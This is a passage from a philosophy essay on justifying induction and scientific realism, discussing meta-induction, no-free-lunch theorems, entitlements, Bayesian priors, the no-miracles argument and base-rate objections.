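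For 10 methods, the bound is about 0.085 per round over 1,000 rounds and 0.0085 over 100,000. The bound holds even if an enemy who can see the weights chooses each day's weather to do as much damage as possible.

A forecaster who knows the number of rounds in advance can do better, and the proof is short. Let each method's weight be e^(−ηL), where L is its total loss so far and η is a fixed number that sets how fast weights fall. The weights all start at 1, so they initially add up to m. At the end they add up to at least e^(−ηB), where B is the best method's total loss, because that method's weight is part of the sum. By a standard inequality for losses between 0 and 1, a round in which the forecaster loses ℓ multiplies the sum by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). She can lose heavily only when methods with a lot of weight also lose heavily, and then their weight drops. Together, these facts imply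 that her total loss exceeds B by at most (ln m)/η + ηn/8. This is smallest when η = √(8 ln m / n), which gives a bound of √(ln m / (2n)) per round, or about 0.034 for 10 methods and 1,000 rounds.

So if the best of ten experts has an average loss of 0.10, hers will be at most about 0.134. But if the best has an average loss of 0.50, hers could be 0.534, which is worse than if she had ignored the experts and said 0.5 every day. The theorem shows that no accessible rival does better in the long run, but not that any forecast will come true or that any of the experts is worth listening to.

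Still, this improves on Reichenbach's result, because the bound applies from the first round and rules out most arbitrary forecasts after enough rounds. It is of little use early on, since with ten methods Schurz's bound after ten rounds is 0.85, and the worst possible loss is 1.

The theorem also applies only to forecasts that can be averaged. A surgeon must either operate or not, and Sterkenburg explains that no method has the guarantee when every forecast must be yes or no. One solution is to choose at random, with probabilities set by the weights, but Schurz objects that this fails if events depend on the choice. He prefers a group of forecasters who divide their yeses and noes in proportion to the weights. The guarantee then covers the group's average success, so it means little for a patient having only one operation.

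### Averages over all possible worlds

The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert is known for a set of results called the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which seem to contradict Schurz's. Suppose it has rained for ten days. One forecaster predicts rain for both of the next two days and another predicts that both will be dry. There are four ways the weather could go:

| Next two days | Correct forecasts, "wet" | Correct forecasts, "dry" |
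|---|---|---|
| Wet, wet | 2 | 0 |
| Wet, dry | 1 | 1 |
| Dry, wet | 1 | 1 |
| Dry, dry | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

If every possible future gets equal weight, the two forecasters do equally well. Wolpert proved that the same holds for any two learning methods when forecasts are scored only as right or wrong and tested only on cases outside the training data. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021) stresses that the theorem does not assume that all worlds are equally likely. He gets a similar result by averaging over every way of assigning probabilities to worlds. If one method does better than another under some of these assignments, it does correspondingly worse under the rest.

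Wolpert's and Schurz's theorems are both correct and don't conflict, because they compare different things. Wolpert compares the averages of two methods over all worlds, while Schurz compares his method with the best accessible one in each world. In most of the worlds that Wolpert counts, the weather has no pattern. Nobody predicts it well there, so keeping up with the best forecaster is easy and means little. Wolpert accepts that when two methods have the same average, one may lose narrowly to the other in many worlds and win by a wide margin in a few, and he regards Schurz's theorem as an example of this. But he denies that the theorem gives anyone a reason to prefer Schurz's method, since in standard decision theory people choose by expected results.

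Schurz replies that giving all worlds equal weight in an average amounts to an assumption about probability. In his lecture slides *Meta-Induction* (2020), he points out that if every series of wet and dry days is equally probable, the probability of rain tomorrow is one half even after a thousand wet days. A person who starts from this assumption can therefore never learn from experience. He argues that averaging over all probability assignments makes the same assumption one level up. Wolpert calls the averages a mathematical tool that carries no such assumption.

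Schurz is right that the theorems give a reason to be indifferent between the two forecasters only if one first decides to count all worlds equally, which nobody has to do. But Wolpert is right, as Hume would have expected, that without some assumption about how to weight the worlds, Schurz cannot say that his method does better on average.

Wolpert and Schurz disagree about *cross-validation*, which means choosing between methods by testing them on data that nobody used to set them up, much as scientists test theories with new experiments. Wolpert imagines someone who instead picks whichever method did worst in the test. He proves that, for some ways of assigning probabilities to worlds, this person does better than a coin toss while the cross-validator does worse. Schurz answers that a meta-inductivist who can see this person's forecasts will soon give them weight and catch up. His answer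 depends on that access, because she may never catch up with a rival whose forecasts she cannot see.

Wolpert also thinks the theorem does little to justify the kind of induction scientists use, because they consider only a few theories at a time and don't revise their choice after each observation. Schurz mentions cases that fit the theorem better, such as researchers combining the results of many studies in a meta-analysis and patients weighing the opinions of two doctors. These are good examples of meta-induction, but they are a small part of what scientists do.

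### From the theorem to ordinary induction

The theorem does not favour science over astrology, since astrologers can be among the experts. Schurz therefore adds a second step, which depends on experience. He says that in many fields some inductive method has been much more successful than every non-inductive one, and that the reverse has not been true in any field. Dawkins's planes and computers would be evidence for this claim. Given this record, the meta-inductive method now gives most weight to ordinary induction, which people are therefore justified in relying on. Schurz thinks his argument avoids Hume's circle because a mathematical proof, rather than induction, justifies moving from the record to the next forecast.

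Sterkenburg thinks the argument achieves a lot, but that it works only if ordinary induction is far ahead of its rivals. Suppose science has 40% of the weight in the meta-inductive forecast and thirty astrologers have 2% each. If scientists put the chance of rain at 0.9 and all the astrologers put it at 0.1, the forecast is 0.42, although science has by far the best individual record. Most people would say that science is further ahead than this, at least in forecasting eclipses, but it is harder to be sure about share prices.

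He adds that the argument justifies following science only for now, because science may lose its lead. That is enough for a passenger boarding a plane this afternoon, but not for an engineer designing a bridge to last a century. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, responded with a version of his method meant to justify general laws as well as the next few predictions.

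New methods also keep appearing. In a sequel, Sterkenburg (2019) argued that a method must stay optimal as the pool of competitors grows. Schurz has a theorem for this case too, provided the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially over time.

Other critics reject the second step altogether. In *Crossing Levels* (2023), Leah Henderson reports that she looked for a convincing argument that carries the justification over from meta-induction to ordinary induction and found none. In *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, Bakshi (2025) asks how we should identify ordinary induction in order to check its record. Schurz and Paul Thorn had suggested using Norton's local facts. Bakshi objects that Norton's approach can approve an inference with no record behind it. For example, Marie Curie inferred that radium chloride forms the same kind of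 crystals as barium chloride. Norton considers this a good inference because of what chemists knew about crystals, but it had no long run of successes for a meta-inductivist to count.

Bakshi's other objection returns to the forecaster from Goodman's problem who plans to stop agreeing with scientists on a chosen date. Even if that date is tomorrow, she gets the same weight as they do. If she and the scientists are the only experts, and they predict 1 while she predicts 0, the meta-inductive forecast is 0.5. Bakshi concludes that the argument does not justify ordinary induction even for now.

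Tomoji Shogenji suggested a solution, which Schurz discusses in his 2023 paper. If we admit a forecaster who switches tomorrow, we should also admit one who switches the day after, another who switches the day after that, and so on. Nearly all of them agree with the scientists about tomorrow. Schurz replied that if we allow forecasters to switch many times, equal numbers will predict each outcome. He relies instead on the fact that nobody has used such methods. He has also proved that a version of his method can do as well as all the switchers in the long run by tracking only the basic methods they switch between, provided the switches become rare enough. That would limit the damage after an unexpected switch, but it gives no reason to expect that one won't happen tomorrow. Schurz has also suggested leaving out the switchers because they are more complex, but Bakshi points out that expecting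 simpler methods to do better is an inductive assumption.

*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues for a more general version of this worry: any procedure for choosing a formal method is itself a choice that needs defending. Schurz can answer part of this, because he proves his theorem instead of inferring it from past cases. But a person still has to decide which experts to include and how to measure their losses. An insurer may care much more about one missed flood than about fifty false alarms, and changing how losses are measured can change which expert ranks first.

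Schurz does not rule out prophecy in advance either, since a meta-inductivist would follow a prophet who forecast better than scientists. The philosopher J. Brian Pitts pointed out that religious people have often defended prophets by citing their track records. In the Hebrew Bible, for example, God expects the Israelites to trust that they will conquer Canaan because of the signs he has already given them. Schurz agrees that this is meta-inductive reasoning. He also agrees that King Croesus, if the story is true, genuinely tested the Greek oracles by checking their answers against the facts.

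Schurz rejects prophecy because its record is poor. He wants successes that several independent observers have recorded, and says that miracle stories mostly come from writers who retold earlier stories. On this account, a believer and a scientist can reason from records to forecasts in the same way, even if one has much better records than the other. But Schurz does assume that people can record past observations reliably, so the harbour master has to trust her logbook's record of which days were wet before she can weight anyone's forecasts.

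## Arguments about starting points: principles accepted without proof

Someone who cannot prove that induction works might assume it. Wesley Salmon thought this conceded the critics' point. In a line that Henderson quotes, he called it "tantamount to making scientific method a matter of faith". Salmon argued in his 1960s book, *The Foundations of Scientific Inference*, that if science is a faith, it is on a par with other faiths, and biologists have no more rational basis for accepting evolution than fundamentalists have for rejecting it. People might as well turn to voodoo, he wrote, which would be cheaper and "more fun". He admitted that he too had faith in the scientific method, but he wanted somebody to justify it.

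Salmon also doubted that assuming uniformity would achieve much because, as with Goodman's emeralds, the assumption doesn't identify which patterns will continue. Someone who takes uniformity on faith still has to find that out, which is most of the work of science. At every American presidential election, for example, someone finds a precinct that has always voted for the winner, and we attribute its record to chance.

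His charge applies to several philosophers who held that people have a right to accept certain principles without proof. They disagreed about where that right comes from, and some of their answers would equally support a right to accept a religious principle.

### Russell's postulates

In 1944, Bertrand Russell saw no alternative to "a dogmatic assertion that we know the inductive principle" except giving up most of science and common sense. Soon afterwards, according to Pincock's *Reichenbach, Russell and Scientific Realism* (2021), he realised that the principle is false if it covers every pattern. For example, every loaf eaten so far was eaten before tomorrow, but that pattern will not hold for a loaf eaten tomorrow. Goodman found a similar problem at about the same time and made it famous with "grue".

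In *Human Knowledge* (1948), Russell therefore replaced the general principle with five narrower postulates. *On the Evolution of Induction in Russell's Philosophy* lists them as quasi-permanence, separable causal lines, continuity in space and time, structure, and analogy. Quasi-permanence means that, just before or after any event, a very similar event very often occurs nearby. For example, a boat at its mooring now was probably there a second ago, looking much the same. Analogy allows people to infer something they can't observe from signs that have accompanied it when they could observe it, as when we take a stranger's groan as a sign of pain.

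Russell thought that experience could not establish these postulates, because people need them to infer anything from experience. He concluded that either "we know something independently of experience, or science is moonshine". His biological account of how we might know it is that animals adapted to their surroundings tend to expect what happens next, and people have refined these expectations into rules. In his view, that is enough for knowledge if the world is as the postulates describe.

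This resembles Van Cleve's view of reliable methods, and a believer can argue the same way. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga has argued that if God exists, he probably gave people a way of knowing him, in which case they can know that he exists without any argument. Russell could answer that natural selection favours accurate expectations, but this would be circular in the same way as Coyne's appeal to natural selection. Henderson adds that Arthur Burks thought there might be several sets of postulates, each suited to a different inductive method, and Russell's account would not help anyone choose between them.

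### Hinges and entitlements

Ludwig Wittgenstein held that a principle's role in inquiry gives us the right to accept it. A historian checks a story about Napoleon, but not whether every report of him is a forgery. A chemist may doubt her result without doubting that the apparatus is in front of her. A *hinge* is a proposition that inquirers take for granted without testing it. "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put," Wittgenstein wrote, in a passage that the philosopher Crispin Wright quotes at the start of *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)* (2014). Wittgenstein denied that we leave hinges alone merely because we lack the time to check everything. If the chemist also doubted her eyes and memory, no instrument reading could give her a reason to doubt her theory.

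This describes well how people inquire, but it is less clear that it justifies their starting points. In a community that settled every question by consulting scripture, the authority of scripture could be a hinge. The philosopher John Bishop's idea of religious "framing principles" is related. Wittgenstein himself imagined people who consult an oracle instead of a physicist, and wondered whether we could call them wrong without just using our own practice to attack theirs.

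Wright (2004), in *Warrant for Nothing*, tried to say when such trust is legitimate. An *entitlement*, as he uses the word, is a right to accept a proposition without having evidence or argument for it. Suppose a woman counts the books on a shelf and gets 26. She has assumed that her eyes and memory are working and that no book vanished during the count. She could have her eyes tested, but then she would have to trust them to read the optician's report. Wright proposes that she may rely on an assumption like this, in an inquiry worth carrying out, if two conditions hold:

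- She has no sufficient reason to think that the assumption is false.
- Any attempt to justify it would need further assumptions that are no more secure, and so on without end.

He has an additional argument for induction. People have to make decisions, and to decide sensibly they need some idea of what each choice would lead to. They can have such an idea only if nature contains regularities they can discover. They have no reason to think nature lacks such regularities, and they know no better way of finding them than induction, so they may trust that the regularities exist.

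Wright uses the word "trust" deliberately. He imagines Robinson Crusoe starving on an island with only an unfamiliar fruit to eat. Like Reichenbach's doctor, Crusoe has good reason to act even if he doubts that it will help. But an engineer who doubts that nature is regular cannot sincerely believe, based on past tests, that her bridge will hold. To believe that, she needs confidence in regularity, which Wright calls "rational trust". This is close to the milder of the two dictionary senses of faith that Park found.

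Wright worried that his conditions might let in "bizarre and irrational prejudices". He tested them on a man who predicts winners at Newmarket by rolling dice for each horse. The man is not entitled to trust his dice, because anyone can compare his predictions with the results, and watching a race is a more secure method than rolling dice. The same reasoning counts against the infallibility of a scripture that describes a worldwide flood, since geologists can look for traces of one.

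An inner sense of God's presence is a harder case. Wright considers a supposed faculty for knowing about other possible worlds, which could be checked only by using it again. He allows that we may turn out to be entitled to trust our basic intuitions about what is possible, but not to accept any particular theory of what makes them true. By that standard, someone might be entitled to trust a religious experience but not a creed. Wright also found that these kinds of entitlement do not cover the existence of a material world, so a believer who claimed an entitlement to accept that God exists would be claiming more than Wright could establish for material objects.

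A further problem is what Wright called *leaching*, in which any risk in a starting point passes to everything that depends on it. For example, a forecast that can be true only if nature stays regular cannot be more probable than that regularity. Moretti and Wright (2022), in *Epistemic entitlement, epistemic risk and leaching*, accept that trusting such starting points is risky but maintain that we keep our claims to ordinary knowledge. *Epistemic entitlement and the leaching problem* argues that the objection still has force. Wright seems to have shown at most that scientists are not being irrational, which falls short of a reason to think that they are right.

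### Clifford's exception

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford declared it wrong in all cases to believe on insufficient evidence, yet he allowed people to assume that nature is uniform. A burnt child dreads the fire because she assumes that today's fire is like yesterday's, and she relies on memory even for the belief that yesterday's fire burned her. Every belief that guides action goes beyond experience in this way, so Clifford asked how far beyond it we may go. He answered that we may assume that what we don't know is like what we do know.

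He gave the example of hydrogen in the sun. Astronomers had inferred its presence from bright lines in the spectroscope, an instrument that spreads light into its colours, because glowing hydrogen produces the same lines in a laboratory. Nobody could go to the sun to check, but the instrument works the same way whatever light enters it. If it gave wrong results for the sun, chemists would have to stop trusting it to test metals on earth. The assumption that the sun's matter is like ours is therefore tied to many others that people can check.

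Clifford seems to break his own rule against believing without sufficient evidence, since any evidence for uniformity already assumes it. He partly avoided this by writing that we have no right to believe nature is absolutely uniform, only to assume it is practically uniform within the range of what people can do and verify. But without that assumption, a child burned by fire still has no evidence that fire will burn tomorrow. In effect, Clifford treated uniformity as part of what makes something evidence, much as Strawson did later.

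Clifford was stricter with religion. He held that if an event fell outside the uniformity of nature, no evidence could give people who hadn't experienced it a right to believe in it. A Christian can fairly object that this rules out all testimony to miracles by relying on an assumption Clifford admitted might not hold everywhere. He could instead have asked for much better testimony for miracles than for ordinary events, and most miracle stories would still have failed.

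### Whether survival and usefulness answer a creationist

In 2012, the philosopher Michael P. Lynch and the physicist Alan Sokal debated in *The New York Times* how to defend science to creationists, who trust scripture over biologists on the history of life. Coyne (2012) quotes both in *How can we justify science?*. Lynch argued that if someone challenges one of your methods, you must defend it by using it, which is circular, defend it by using another method, which then needs its own defence, or admit that you have no reason to trust it.

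Sokal replied that creationists already accept the ordinary principles of evidence. On a jury, they weigh testimony and allow for honest mistakes as other people do. But they add a special principle, that one particular book is infallible, and we can ask them how it fits with the principles they use everywhere else. Scholars who apply the ordinary principles to that book find that it contradicts itself and that its authors did not witness the events they described.

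Sokal also argued that our basic ways of reasoning are generally reliable because they evolved. Lynch agreed that induction helped our ancestors survive, but he called this a practical reason for using it rather than an epistemic one (a reason to think it leads to the truth). He has a point, because a habit can aid survival without producing true beliefs. A deer that bolts at every rustle may outlive one that waits to see what made the noise, even though most of its alarms are false. Sokal's argument has another drawback when addressed to creationists, who reject evolution.

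Coyne preferred to point to results. Vaccination wiped out smallpox, a disease people had once taken for a sign of God's displeasure. He asked readers whether they would rather live in a world with science and no religion or one with religion and no science, and thought only crackpots would choose the second. He may be right, but people can choose the first for benefits such as dentistry, and their choice is not evidence about the age of the earth. Creationists can accept every vaccine and still deny that the methods behind vaccines work for studying the distant past.

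Lynch is therefore right that neither defence would move somebody who rejected scientific methods altogether. Sokal's reply is better because creationists don't reject them altogether. Lynch still recommended observation and experiment, partly because almost everyone can appeal to them. Coyne objected that everyone can appeal to revelation too. But people who read the same thermometer usually agree about the temperature, whereas revelations conflict and the people who receive them have no agreed way to decide between them. Lynch's argument is a good reason for schools to prefer observation, though agreement alone does not make a reading accurate.

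### A small prior for order

In a 2008 essay, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky defended relying on starting points but argued that none should be exempt from examination. He said people should examine their principles using everything they have, including those same principles. To decide whether to trust his brain, for example, he uses it to consider how often it gets things right and how it evolved. He admitted that this is a loop, like the rule-circular arguments for induction, but distinguished it from trusting a sheet of paper that reads "everything on this sheet is true" and gives a false mass for the helium atom. We can see how evolution might have led brains to match the world, but nothing about how the words got onto the paper gives us a reason to think they match any real atom.

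In *You only need faith in two things*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to assume as little as possible. The first assumption is, roughly, that the strongest mathematics you use is free of contradictions. The second is that induction has a *prior*, a probability before any evidence comes in, that is not vanishingly small. Bayes's theorem, which follows from the axioms of probability, then raises the probability of whichever hypothesis made the evidence more likely.

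Suppose a newcomer to a harbour wonders about the lighthouse. She gives a probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that the lamp is lit every evening. Otherwise, she thinks, each evening is like the toss of a fair coin. Every lit evening is twice as likely on the first hypothesis as on the second, so it doubles the odds in favour of the first:

| Lit evenings in a row | Probability that the lamp is always lit |
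|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 51% |
| 30 | 99.9% |

A counter-inductivist will change his mind if he allows a slight chance that he is wrong. Suppose that after n lit evenings he gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that the next will be lit, where an ordinary inductive rule gives (n + 1)/(n + 2). Over the first ten lit evenings, the ordinary rule gives the whole run a probability 3,628,800 times higher than his. If he began with odds of a million to one against the ordinary rule, he now favours it by more than three to one. Papineau thought that nobody could argue a counter-inductivist out of his rule, but he was describing one who used it to judge everything, including the rule itself.

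But the newcomer considered only two hypotheses. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested a third kind, in which a regularity holds until a certain date and then stops. This raises Goodman's problem again. If the newcomer had given 99% to "lit until the end of 2030, then dark" and 1% to "always lit", the odds between them would stay at 99 to 1 until 2031, because both predict every evening before then equally well.

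Yudkowsky answered that she would make only one mistake before the evidence corrected her. To be wrong every evening, she would have to spread her suspicion over endless dates. If she is 99% sure of darkness on each of a hundred evenings, she must have started with a probability of no more than 1 in 10^200 that the lamp is always lit. He is right, but a single mistake can last a lifetime. Another commenter imagined someone who is almost certain that God will send everyone to hell on 1 January 2050 unless he joins a monastery. He can't learn that he is wrong until he has spent his life there.

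The inductive assumption is therefore in the priors, and the theorem only works out its consequences. Yudkowsky made this point in 2008 with an example in which someone draws three red balls and six white ones from an urn. If you start by assuming that every proportion of red is equally likely, and that each draw has the same chance of being red, the probability that the next ball is red is 4/11. If you know that the urn started with ten balls of each colour and that nobody has put any back, it is 7/11. The same nine draws make red less likely than white under the first prior and more likely under the second. So his "faith" in induction has to include some view about which patterns should get a fair share of the probability, which is a larger assumption than his title suggests.

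### Why not start with scripture?

If science may start from unproved principles, believers can ask why they may not start from scripture. The psychologist Dzhafarov (2005), in *Justification, Skepticism, Irreverence*, describes a Muslim scholar who told him that faith in the Koran was no more arbitrary than faith in the external world, unless someone could prove that the world exists. Dzhafarov tests such arguments by asking whether they would equally support a position the speaker rejects. He had asked the same scholar why he accepted the Koran on one man's testimony but not the Book of Mormon, which has the same kind of support. "Everyone has to start somewhere" would justify either book, so it can't be a reason to choose one over the other. It would also justify counter-induction, so scientists can't rely on it either and need some difference between their starting points and the believer's.

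Sokal's point about shared principles applies to reading scripture. Someone who consults scripture has to trust her eyes to read it and her memory to recall it. She also relies on induction when she expects the words to be the same tomorrow. A geologist can work without assuming that any book is infallible, but nobody can use scripture without these ordinary principles. This doesn't make the principles true, though a believer who attacks them is also attacking her own access to scripture.

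She therefore makes all the geologist's assumptions and at least one more. The preference for fewer assumptions follows here from probability alone, so it isn't another article of faith. Two claims together can't be more probable than either one by itself. If the ordinary principles have a probability of 0.9, the probability that they are true and a book is also infallible is at most 0.9. Scientists also add claims whenever they propose a theory. In either case the extra claim needs evidence, and saying "we all start somewhere" doesn't provide any.

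People can also treat a starting point as open to revision. Yudkowsky insisted that his assumption was not equivalent to assigning a probability of 1 to a Christian doctrine. By Bayes's theorem, no evidence can lower a probability of 1. But believers need not be so certain. Yudkowsky wrote that if the Bible had contained the periodic table centuries before chemists worked it out, he would take more seriously its claim to come from God. A believer could accept the same test, and many Christians have given up a six-day creation because of what geologists found. Openness to revision separates dogmatic people from everyone else, including some religious people.

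Together these replies defeat Salmon's inference that a science with unproved starting points must be on a par with every other faith. They are strongest against a scripture that contradicts geology or medicine, because the believer already uses the principles that count against it. They are much weaker against someone who reasons like everyone else about rocks and diseases and adds only a belief in God from which she expects nothing observable to follow. She still has to support that extra assumption, but no geological finding conflicts with it.

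## Arguments from explanation and probability: from a theory's success to its truth

Even if induction works, so that planes will keep flying and antibiotics will keep curing infections, Dawkins would still need an argument that the theories behind them are true.

The best-known argument from success to truth is the *no-miracles argument*, which comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. He wrote in 1975 that scientific realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science ...". *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (Magnus and Callender, 2004) gives the example of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact. Physicists have used it to predict the strength of an electron's magnetism to better than one part in a billion. We should expect such accuracy if the theory is roughly true, but it would be an extraordinary coincidence if electrons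 did not exist or were nothing like what the theory describes.

Realists say "roughly" because present theories can't all be exactly true. Quantum mechanics and general relativity, for example, don't fit together. Musgrave, in *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, suggests a simple way to understand approximate truth. At two minutes past four, "it is four o'clock" is false, but "it is four o'clock, give or take five minutes" is true. A false theory can also have a true part. "All swans are white" is false because Australasia has black ones, but it works well for birdwatchers in Europe, where all swans are white.

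People can use Putnam's argument to defend one theory or science as a whole. In the first version, a particular theory has made striking predictions, so it is probably close to the truth. In the second, scientists keep producing theories that work, so their methods must generally lead them to theories that are close to the truth. Magnus and Callender call the first kind of argument *retail* and the second *wholesale*. The philosopher John Worrall defends only the retail kind. In *Miracles, Pessimism and Scientific Realism*, he doubts that there is any such thing as the success of science in general, because he sees nothing in sociology or dietetics to compare with the successes of physics.

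### Inference to the best explanation

Both versions are usually forms of *inference to the best explanation*, accepting a claim because it explains the facts better than the available alternatives. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who rejects the no-miracles argument, gave an everyday example. He hears scratching in the wall and little feet at midnight, his cheese disappears, and he concludes that a mouse has moved in.

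Not every explanation deserves belief. Musgrave notes that we could explain the fossils of sea creatures on mountain tops by saying that Martians put them there to surprise us. Even the best available explanation may be false, because the true one may not have occurred to anybody. Musgrave therefore concludes only that it is reasonable to believe the best available explanation tentatively. If someone blames a mouse for missing cheese and later learns that her son took it, her belief was wrong but not unreasonable. The philosopher Peter Lipton added that the best explanation must also be good enough. A detective with only one suspect and hardly any evidence against him should keep looking.

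Some successes need no explanation. Musgrave imagines a scientist who guesses that one quantity, P, depends on another, Q, in a straight line. She finds that P is 3 when Q is 0 and 10 when Q is 1, so she concludes that P = 7Q + 3. Her formula fits both measurements, but only because she used them to work it out. If she then measures P when Q is 3 and gets 24, her formula has passed a test it could have failed. The result is a *novel prediction*, a correct prediction of something the theory was not built to fit.

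Worrall's main example is the white spot. The French physicist Augustin Fresnel held that light consists of waves. Siméon Poisson worked out that, if so, the centre of the shadow of a small round disc should be as bright as if the disc were not there. Most of Fresnel's colleagues thought this refuted his theory, but François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. Fresnel had not known about this consequence when he developed the theory, so he cannot have adjusted the theory to fit it.

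The philosopher Richard Boyd used inference to the best explanation to defend scientific method as a whole. Scientists rely on accepted theories when they design instruments, choose experiments and decide which errors to guard against. An archaeologist who carbon-dates a bone, for example, relies on nuclear physics for the carbon's decay rate. If such theories were badly wrong, the methods that depend on them should keep giving bad results. These methods mostly give good results, and Boyd argued that the only scientifically plausible explanation is that the theories are approximately true. If he was right, scientists have been finding approximately true theories by looking for good explanations, which is a reason to trust them when they reason this way again.

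### Explaining success without truth

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), van Fraassen explained the success of science without mentioning truth. Scientists discard theories whose predictions fail, so the ones still in use are successful. He compared this to Darwin's account of why mice run from cats, in which the mice that didn't run left no descendants.

Van Fraassen's selection account explains why today's textbooks contain successful theories, but not why any one of those theories succeeds. Suppose a shop sells only watches that have kept good time for a month. This policy explains why all the watches in the shop are accurate, but you would have to examine a particular watch's mechanism to learn why it is accurate. The policy also doesn't explain why a watch keeps time underwater, if nobody had tested it there. Novel predictions likewise succeed where the theory had not been tested, so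 they are the successes that the selection account explains least well.

Van Fraassen did not think that every regularity needs an explanation. His view, *constructive empiricism*, is that science aims at theories that are *empirically adequate*, meaning that everything they say about observable things is true. Someone who accepts a theory need only believe that it is empirically adequate, and can leave open whether the unobservable things in it exist. By "observable" he meant detectable by the unaided senses. The moons of Jupiter count, because an astronaut could see them up close, but bacteria don't. A patient can therefore trust an antibiotic without believing that the bacteria it is supposed to kill exist.

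Most people will find van Fraassen's position too cautious. It is hard to see why the limits of human eyesight should decide what it is reasonable to believe. But he takes less risk than a realist, because every true theory is empirically adequate, while an empirically adequate theory may be false. Realists add the claim that the theory is also true about what we can't observe, and they need to support it, just as believers do when they add an infallible scripture to the ordinary principles of evidence.

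Musgrave defends the extra claim because he thinks it explains something. "It is raining" explains why the streets are wet, but "everything looks as if it were raining" does not. Similarly, a theory's truth would explain why all its predictions are correct, whereas its empirical adequacy is just the fact that they are correct. Musgrave admits that no observation could favour one claim over the other, but he thinks we can still choose between them. He cites the Victorian naturalist Philip Gosse, who proposed that God had created the world recently, with the fossils already in the rocks. No geological evidence could refute this, but people rejected it anyway.

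Gosse's critics were right to reject his story, but constructive empiricists can reject it too, because dinosaurs were large enough to see. Van Fraassen only declines to say whether electrons exist, and doesn't propose a strange alternative to them. Musgrave shows that realism explains more than constructive empiricism does, but he needs a further reason to think the explanation is true.

Worrall answers that constructive empiricists also rule out coincidences. Johannes Kepler found that the positions of the planets recorded by Tycho Brahe fitted ellipses. As the mathematician Henri Poincaré pointed out, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if Tycho had looked only when a planet happened to be crossing its ellipse. Everyone concludes that the planets follow the ellipses the rest of the time too. Worrall regards this as practically the same reasoning as the no-miracles argument. The two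 are similar, but anyone can check Kepler's conclusion by looking at Mars on a night when Tycho didn't, while electrons can't be observed directly.

### The charge of circularity

Van Fraassen and others doubt that we can learn about unobservable things by inferring the best explanation. Boyd replied that the truth of scientific theories is the best explanation of their success. The philosopher Arthur Fine argued in 1984 that this defence is circular because it relies on the kind of inference being questioned. He thought that a defence of a method should use stricter standards than the method itself. The mathematician David Hilbert had made a similar demand when he set out to prove that mathematics is free of contradictions.

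Stathis Psillos, a leading defender of realism, replied that the argument is only rule-circular, like the inductive defence of induction. Like that defence, Boyd's argument could have failed, because if methods based on accepted theories had kept giving bad results, realists would have had no success to explain. But Papineau could point out that his audience, like everyone, already makes inductions, whereas Boyd needs to convince constructive empiricists, who get by without inferring that unobservable things exist. Magnus and Callender conclude that arguments like Boyd's can reassure realists but can't settle the dispute.

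Frost-Arnold, in *The No-Miracles Argument for Realism*, raises a different problem for Boyd, Putnam and Psillos, who thought that philosophers should use the same methods as scientists. He argues that scientists normally reject an explanation if it makes no new predictions and doesn't connect facts that had seemed unrelated. A doctor in a Molière play gives such an explanation when he says that opium makes people sleepy because it has a "dormitive virtue", which adds nothing to the observation that opium makes people sleepy.

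Frost-Arnold also gives a real example from biology. Around 1900, Hans Driesch found that when he divided a very early sea urchin embryo in two, each half could grow into a normal but smaller adult. A machine cut in half does not do this, so Driesch concluded that a non-physical factor, which he called an *entelechy*, directs the embryo's growth. No better explanation was available, and biologists still don't understand everything about how embryos develop. But most of his colleagues rejected entelechies, and Driesch himself agreed that they led to no new testable claims.

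Frost-Arnold thinks wholesale realism has the same fault. Adding "and this theory is approximately true" to quantum electrodynamics doesn't let physicists predict anything they couldn't predict before. Realists might say they expect the theory to succeed in new applications, but so does someone who believes only that well-established theories are empirically successful. Realists might also predict that scientists will rarely replace successful theories with radically different ones. To derive this, they would have to assume that scientists rarely give up a true theory. Frost-Arnold adds that scientists prefer small changes to large ones, which would make such replacements rare whether or not realism is true.

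This is a good objection to treating realism as a scientific hypothesis, but it does not affect retail arguments. Physicists accepted atoms because of evidence such as Jean Perrin's 1908 experiments on the jittery movement of tiny particles in water, which agreed with predictions Albert Einstein had made by assuming that water consists of molecules. They did not rely on the general claim that successful theories are usually true. Worrall, who considers realism a philosophical view and not a scientific one, does not expect it to make predictions.

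*Realism and the Failure of Science* (2021) argues that realism is not the only explanation of science's success, and that science's occasional failures support realism better than its successes do. A failed prediction suggests that the world is independent of what scientists believe about it. But realists also claim that the surviving theories are roughly true, and failures do little to support that claim.

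### The base-rate objection

In 2000, the philosopher Colin Howson objected that the no-miracles argument fails even if its premises are true. He argued that, granting that true theories nearly always succeed and false ones hardly ever do, a successful theory may still be false, because there may be far more false theories than true ones to begin with.

Magnus and Callender explain this with a medical test. Suppose one person in a thousand has a disease. The test always detects it, but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If a thousand people take the test, about 51 will test positive, and only one of them will be ill. So a positive result means about a 2% chance of having the disease. Many people, including doctors, guess 95%. They neglect the *base rate*, which here is the share of people who have the disease.

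For theories, the base rate is the share of true ones among all the candidates, before anyone considers their success. Suppose that 95% of true theories succeed and 5% of false ones do. Out of 100,000 theories, we would then get:

| Base rate | True and successful | False and successful | Share of successful theories that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
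| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |

Success is good evidence in every row. At a base rate of 1%, success makes a theory sixteen times as likely to be true. But five out of six successful theories would still be false, so anyone who believed a theory because it succeeded would usually be wrong.

The base rate is difficult to find out. Magnus and Callender doubt that anyone could list all the theories that scientists have considered. Counting only the theories that scientists now accept would not help, because scientists chose them largely for their success. If realists had an independent way to tell how many theories are true, they would no longer need the no-miracles argument. If they assume that many are true, they are assuming most of what they want to prove. The same problem affects the pessimistic induction, the argument that present theories are probably false because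 many successful past theories were false.

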